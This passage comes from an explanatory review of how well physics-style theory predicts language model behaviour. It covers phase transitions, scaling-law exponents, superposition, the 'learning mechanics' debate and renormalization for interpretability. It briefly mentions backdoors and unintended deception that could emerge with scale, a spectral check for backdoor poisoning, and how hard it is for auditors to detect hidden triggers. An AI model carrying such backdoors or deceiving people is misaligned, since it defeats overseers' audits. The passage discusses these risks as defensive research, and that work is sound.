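The link to the O(N) model is also an analogy. In that model only neighbours interact, while attention can connect any two tokens, so Sun and Haghighat keep the strong connections and assume that the rest don't affect the transition. They conjecture that text generation has the same critical behaviour as a magnet on a higher-dimensional grid, and infer from the energy curves that the grid has 6 to 7 dimensions. They propose using the energy to decide whether a model needs more parameters or cleaner data,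 but they did not predict the temperature of 1.2 or the change at 7 billion parameters in advance.

### A small transformer and a random grammar

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* looks for a transition during training, using five runs of a 3.6-million-parameter model that learns to write Shakespeare letter by letter. The average length of the model's correct words rose from about 1.5 letters to 2.5 in an S-shaped curve, and the main statistical changes occurred around epochs 230 to 250. The loss showed no abrupt change.

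The paper counts correct words in windows of 21 words and divides the variance of the count by its mean. During training, this ratio fell from near 1 to well below 1 for correct words and rose towards 1 for incorrect words. The paper presents this as a sign of hidden order.

But the same pattern can arise simply because the model makes fewer mistakes. If each word is correct independently with probability $p$, the ratio is $1-p$ for correct words and $p$ for incorrect ones. As $p$ rises from 0.05 to 0.9, the ratio for correct words falls from 0.95 to 0.1, and the ratio for incorrect words rises from 0.05 to 0.9. Word correctness is also an all-or-nothing score on a word's letters, the kind of metric that Schaeffer and colleagues warn about. The phase transition here is an analogy, with no equations to predict when it will occur, and the evidence comes from only one size of model.

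In *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions*, Toji, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) study a random grammar without a neural network. Their program grows a sentence from a single symbol. In the main simulations, a symbol can split into two copies of itself or change to match its neighbours, and a temperature controls how often it changes regardless of them. With 20 kinds of symbol, they found a transition at a temperature of about 0.24, below which the correlation between distant symbols weakened only as a power of the distance.

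Toji and colleagues compared sentences of 16 to 4,096 symbols, and the signs of a transition became stronger with sentence length, as they should if the transition is real. Physicists don't expect a transition in a one-dimensional chain at equilibrium if only nearby symbols interact. The team suggests that symbols now far apart were close together when the sentence was short, and that traces of their interaction remain.

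The paper concludes that the transition comes from the intrinsic nature of language, which is a strong claim to base on a grammar that treats all its symbols alike. It also mentions that DeGiuli's earlier random language model led to a dispute over that model's transition. The simulation involves no learning, so it doesn't predict the abilities of a trained model.

### The record of 2026

Some benchmark scores still rise very quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported that the best score of any leading model was 0.50%. In September, it reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its Standard harness, the software that connects every developer's model to the puzzles in the same way. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, rose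 steadily. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the index had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024.

These scores come from different companies' models, which vary in design, data and training methods. They show change over time, not along one scaling curve, so they can't reveal a threshold in size.

A benchmark score can also rise rapidly while progress is steady. A score of 0.50% corresponds to odds of 1 to 199, and 62.7% to odds of about 1.7 to 1. If the odds had grown by the same factor each week, the score in late July would have been roughly 30%. On 24 July, the ARC Prize Foundation reported 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The three scores are consistent with steady growth in the odds, but are too few to establish a trend.

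### Warnings from small models

If a small model can't help with a cyberattack, its developer needs to know whether a larger one could. Wei and colleagues warn that risks such as backdoor vulnerabilities, unintended deception and harmful content could emerge in the same way as abilities. Schaeffer was more reassuring in an article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI. He said that bigger models perform better, but that there is no evidence that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts.

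However, a cyberattack usually either works or fails, so the harsh score may describe the danger better than the number of correct tokens. The smoother measure is still useful for forecasting. Suppose a small model gets 0.1% of ten-token answers completely right, and a model ten times as large gets 3.1%. Both appear to fail the test, but the loss per token has halved, from 0.69 to 0.35. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase in size, the next two models will get about 18% and 42% right.

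The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar forecast, in which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate and registered its predictions before training finished, and they were mostly accurate. But the forecast left out the 15 hardest problems, and the method fails if small models never succeed, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

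Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on a task lowers the size at which models begin to beat chance. They could in some cases use the amount of this reduction to predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would beat chance without fine-tuning.

Neither forecast concerned a dangerous ability. Both methods also require a test for the ability, so they can't forecast abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Wei and colleagues point out that we probably don't know the full range of tasks a language model can perform, because its pretraining doesn't explicitly include them.

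## How well the theory has predicted practice, and who disputes it

OpenAI made its forecast for GPT-4 by extending a curve fitted to smaller models, which requires no theory of why models improve. A successful theory would let researchers calculate the curve instead of fitting it. The table sorts the main results from the physicists' methods by whether the calculation came before the measurement and whether anyone uses the result outside research.

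| Result | Calculated first? | Tested on | Used outside research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| µP's scaling of learning rates with width | Yes | Language models with up to 6.7 billion parameters | Yes |
| Learning rate proportional to batch size | No, engineers had the rule first | Image classifiers | Yes |
| Learning curves from a kernel's eigenvalues | Yes | Networks in the lazy regime | No |
| Loss curves and representations from DMFT | Yes | Networks trained on ten photographs | No |
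| Averages from cumulant propagation | Yes | Untrained networks | No |
| Sharpness levelling off at $2/\eta$ | No, experiments showed it first | Real networks, full-batch training | No |
| Poisoning rate at which a spectrum reveals a backdoor | No | A rough check on published numbers | No |
| Heavy-tailed weight spectra as a sign of quality | No | Published models | Yes, with no test of the benefit |

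µP is the only result here that theorists predicted first and engineers then adopted. Part of the reason may be that it needs almost no information about the data. The rule follows from how sums grow with width, so it is the same for photographs and for text. Predicting what a network will learn from text is a harder problem.

Explaining a known fact can lead to new predictions. Take a network whose output is the product $ab$ of two weights. When training takes very small steps, $a$ changes in proportion to $b$ and $b$ in proportion to $a$, so $a^2-b^2$ stays constant. Theorists first noticed this in deep linear networks, then traced it to a symmetry of the network, whose output doesn't change when $a$ is doubled and $b$ is halved. Simon and colleagues describe how the same argument led to conserved quantities in nonlinear networks, including one for attention, and to predictions of how random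 batches slightly break the conservation.

They also count theoretically motivated optimizers among the practical gains, but their open problems include why Adam and Muon beat plain SGD on large language models.

### An exponent for natural language

A language model's loss falls roughly as $L_\infty + A P^{-\alpha}$, where $P$ is the number of training tokens and $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how much more data it takes to lower the loss further. Simon and colleagues call predicting such exponents a decisive test for any theory of scaling.

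Several theories derive the exponent of a scaling law from the data. One uses the eigenvalues of a fixed kernel, the quantization model uses how often a model needs each skill, and others use the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) say that none of these theories had quantitatively predicted the exponent of a modern language model, and they offer a formula that does.

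Their argument begins with how far back a model can usefully look. For tokens $n$ positions apart, let $C(n)$ be the matrix that records how much more or less often each pair occurs together than chance would predict. Its largest singular value falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. With $P$ training tokens, sampling error in the matrix is about $P^{-1/2}$, so the correlation is detectable only while $n^{-\beta}$ is larger than that. The useful context therefore reaches back

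$$n^* \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

tokens. Next, let $H_n$ be the uncertainty that remains about the next token when the previous $n$ are known. Suppose it approaches its floor as $n^{-\gamma}$, and that the model quickly learns to make nearly full use of the context within its reach. The loss above the floor is then proportional to

$$(n^*)^{-\gamma} \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents on TinyStories (short stories written by language models) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). The last column gives the extra data needed to halve the loss above the floor, with the range implied by their error estimates.

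| Text | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Predicted $\alpha$ | Data needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 42 times as much (33 to 56) |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 136 times as much (65 to 394) |

They then trained transformers from scratch on increasing amounts of each dataset. On WikiText, the measured exponent agreed with the prediction, within its 95% interval, for all eight points on the learning curve. On TinyStories, it agreed for up to 10 of the first 12. They also plotted a separate learning curve for each context length, and the curves lined up after rescaling by the two measured exponents.

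The match is impressive, but no one could yet use the formula to make a forecast before training anything, because the value of $\gamma$ comes from the loss of the best-trained model at different context lengths. Other designs, some of them not transformers, gave similar values, so $\gamma$ does seem to be a property of the text. The researchers also had to choose a value of $\beta$ for WikiText, where correlations fall at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at another beyond that. They used the first rate because their models could not reach past that range.

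The formula also assumes fast learning, which limits where it applies. Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed that, for contexts of up to 12 tokens, the remaining error falls faster than the overall loss. They expect the assumption to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks, which would need far more data to use a long context well.

### Power laws without power-law data

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, question whether scaling laws need any power law in the data. They trained small transformers to predict random walks on a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 links. Neither the graph nor the walks contain a power law, yet the excess loss fell as a power of the amount of data $P$, with an exponent of about 0.75. A program that estimates each step's probability from how often it has seen that step would also produce a power law, with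 expected excess loss falling as $1/P$.

A power law in the loss is therefore weak evidence of a power law in the data. This doesn't refute Cagnetta and colleagues, because only the current node in a random walk helps predict the next one, so all the remaining error is of the kind they assume disappears quickly. An exponent of 0.75 is indeed much larger than 0.185.

The two papers disagree more seriously about language. Barkeshli and colleagues measured a data exponent of about 0.5 on web text and on simplified versions of it, roughly three times the values that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted. The two groups used different texts and models, and they also treated the floor differently. Barkeshli and colleagues estimate it as part of the fit and report that leaving it out can more than halve an exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues fit $\gamma$ to the loss itself, in effect setting the floor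 to zero. If the learning curve is also fitted with a floor of zero, prediction and measurement can agree over the tested range and still give the wrong rate beyond it.

Measuring differences in loss can avoid the problem, because the floor cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, gave four open language models a stretch of preceding text, then twice as much, and recorded how much the extra context improved their predictions. On 500 books and 500 scientific documents, the benefit of doubling the context shrank as a power of the context length over three orders of magnitude, with exponents of 0.27 to 0.38. With an exponent of 0.3, each doubling helps about 19% less than the one before.

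These values are close to those for $\gamma$, which suggests that ignoring the floor did not badly distort $\gamma$. They also support the formula's assumption about entropy at distances much longer than the few tens of tokens that Cagnetta and colleagues' models could use. But Lufkin and colleagues found no single power law for computer code or for proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. In code, the benefit of doubling the context stayed flat up to about a thousand bytes. A developer whose training data include a lot of code could not use a single value of $\gamma$ in the formula.

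### Exponents for model size

Another theory concerns how the loss falls as a model gets wider. A model has to represent far more words and concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied this in a small network trained to compress $n$ features into $m$ dimensions and recover them.

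If the network represents only the $m$ most frequent features and ignores the rest, its loss depends on how common the ignored ones are. With frequencies proportional to $k^{-a}$ for the $k$-th most common feature, the loss falls as $m^{-(a-1)}$. If the network represents all the features, the loss comes from their overlaps instead. Among $n$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, at least one pair must have a squared overlap of

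$$\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)},$$

which is close to $1/m$ when $n$ is much larger than $m$. The loss should then halve when the width doubles, unless the frequencies are very uneven.

Across four families of open language models, Liu and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, and they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 for DeepMind's Chinchilla models. Both are near 1 but fall short by about twice their stated errors. Superposition also isn't the only possible explanation for an exponent near 1. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier model in which loss falls as one over width because many noisy components do the same job and their errors average out. They found that the overlaps between the language models' token vectors shrink as $1/m$, but so do the overlaps between random vectors. Their theory leaves out the transformer's layers, so it can't predict the exponent for the total number of parameters.

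Two other papers start from Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) uses it to derive how vocabulary grows with the length of a text, then how entropy grows, and finally the scaling laws. Cagnetta and colleagues call the construction highly stylized. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026), Enoch and Dohmatob calculate how the loss depends on width, vocabulary size and the Zipf exponent. Their curves closely matched experiments on two collections of English text, but the model predicts each token only from the one before it.

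Simon and colleagues cite Cagnetta and colleagues' work as progress, but conclude that no framework can yet robustly predict exponents across realistic settings. Even a perfect formula for the average loss would fail the relevance test, though the intermediate result about context comes a little closer to passing. By the TinyStories figures, doubling the distance over which a model can connect tokens takes about 3.4 times as much data. If a dangerous ability depended on connecting distant passages, a developer might use this ratio to estimate how much data a model would need to acquire it.

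### The argument over "learning mechanics"

Simon and his thirteen co-authors believe these separate results are the start of a unified science, which they call learning mechanics. Several of them helped produce the results, including the neural tangent kernel and DMFT for deep networks. They expect the theory to relate to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained network's internal mechanisms, much as physics relates to biology.

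Their case for safety is partly political, since governments will probably need to regulate AI and it is hard to regulate a technology nobody can describe clearly. The other part concerns the assumptions behind interpretability, for example that a concept corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, or that only a few concepts are active at once. If theorists could derive when these assumptions hold, auditors would know when to trust the tools that rely on them.

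Lawrence Chan, who wrote *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, was sceptical when he first reviewed their paper. He thought the applications were weak for such a confident title. Most of the research explained facts that experimenters already knew, and engineers he had talked to did not find it useful for language models.

Simon and colleagues answer that theories of individual parts can help long before a theory of the whole exists. They point to µP, data attribution with the neural tangent kernel, and the scaling laws developers use to allocate computing power. The first two are fair examples. But experimenters discovered the scaling laws, and theorists still can't reliably calculate the exponents, so they show the value of measurement more than of theory.

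Chan also objected that learning mechanics isn't aimed at finding out what any particular network computes. An auditor would need to know that to tell a backdoored model from a nearly identical clean one. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They hope it will help by making interpretability more rigorous, but they list a formal definition of a "feature" as an unsolved problem.

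A few days later, a comment from Dmitry Vaintrob prompted Chan to reread the mean-field work, and he partly changed his mind. He now recommends that work and Tensor Programs to newcomers who like mathematics more than engineering. He still thinks theorists are far from explaining why large networks generalize, why particular architectures work, or which features a network will learn.

One reader asked whether singular learning theory had already explained generalization. Others replied that the theory describes a Bayesian learner, and that it shows very large models don't have to generalize badly but doesn't explain why trained models generalize well.

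Simon and colleagues also respond to people who have lost patience after decades of work. They say that deep learning's success is recent and has given theorists many new phenomena to study, and that most major sciences took decades to develop. These are reasons to keep trying, but they don't show that this approach will succeed.

### Is the missing piece a theory of data?

A commenter on Chan's review argued instead that if such sophisticated mathematics still has so little to do with leading models, the important complexity probably lies in the data. A network can generalize only because its training text and its later tasks share some structure, and theorists have no good way to describe that structure. The width theories, for example, take any distribution of data as an input but don't explain what distinguishes useful text from gibberish.

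Chan replied that the failure of one kind of theory is not evidence that another will succeed. He added that generalization depends on the learner as well as the data, since a rock learns nothing from any text. Experiments in 2016 had already shown that networks can memorize random labels, so theorists had known for a decade that generalization depends on the target.

The work on exponents supports Simon and colleagues' answer that both kinds of theory are necessary. The formula $\gamma/(2\beta)$ contains only properties of the text, as the commenter would hope. But it holds only for learners that quickly exploit the context within their reach, and the data alone don't determine which learners do.

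Experiments could settle some of the dispute. Simon and colleagues describe a belief common among theorists, the "discretization hypothesis", that a real network is a rough approximation to an infinite one. On this view, finite size saves computation but otherwise tends to make performance worse. Finding a general benefit of finite size that could not be obtained any other way would disprove the hypothesis and remove the justification for much of the reasoning from infinite limits.

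### A simpler model with more uses

In the same exchange, Chan compared deep learning theory with toy models of superposition, which use much less mathematics. Anthropic introduced the best-known one in 2022, and Liu and colleagues adapted it for their scaling theory. A network can store three features in two dimensions as unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of $-0.5$. When only the first feature is active, the network reads out 1, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$, and a ReLU recovers the input exactly by setting the negative values to zero. If the first two features are active together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well when features are rarely active at the same time.

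This picture suggested a way to separate the features again, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers can then examine those directions one at a time. According to Chan, at least one leading AI company uses variants of the method in production. Chan also says that toy models of superposition have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory.

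Defenders of learning mechanics could reasonably count the toy model as an example of their approach, since they too recommend studying simple, solvable systems. But its success supports Chan's point that a theory's usefulness has not depended on how advanced its mathematics is. The two fields' goals can also conflict. Liu and colleagues propose encouraging superposition to make smaller models perform better, which could make the features harder for interpretability researchers to separate.

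### Renormalization as a tool for interpretability

Alignment researchers have also proposed borrowing renormalization, the method behind the 2026 agenda for scale-aware interpretability. The method is exact for a chain of atoms whose magnets each point up or down and interact only with their neighbours. If neighbouring magnets have a correlation of 0.76, averaging over every second atom gives a shorter chain of the same kind, with a correlation of $0.76^2\approx0.58$ between neighbours. Repeating the step gives 0.33 and then 0.11. Each new chain has half as many atoms but still predicts the behaviour of the remaining atoms exactly.

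Interpretability lacks this kind of accounting, so a researcher who explains a model with a few hundred features usually can't say how much the explanation's omissions might matter. With the bound that the agenda aims for, a partial explanation would provide a partial guarantee. Simon and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Greenspan and colleagues as one of a growing number of calls for rigorous foundations in interpretability, but they themselves use renormalization only as an analogy for why different networks behave alike.

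The analogy has two weak points. In the chain, position determines which atoms to average over, but the neurons in a layer have no natural order, so researchers must first decide what counts as fine detail. More seriously, physicists usually discard details that have little effect on typical large-scale behaviour, and a backdoor is such a detail. To be useful against hidden triggers, the bound would have to hold for the worst input, which is more than physicists usually require of renormalization.
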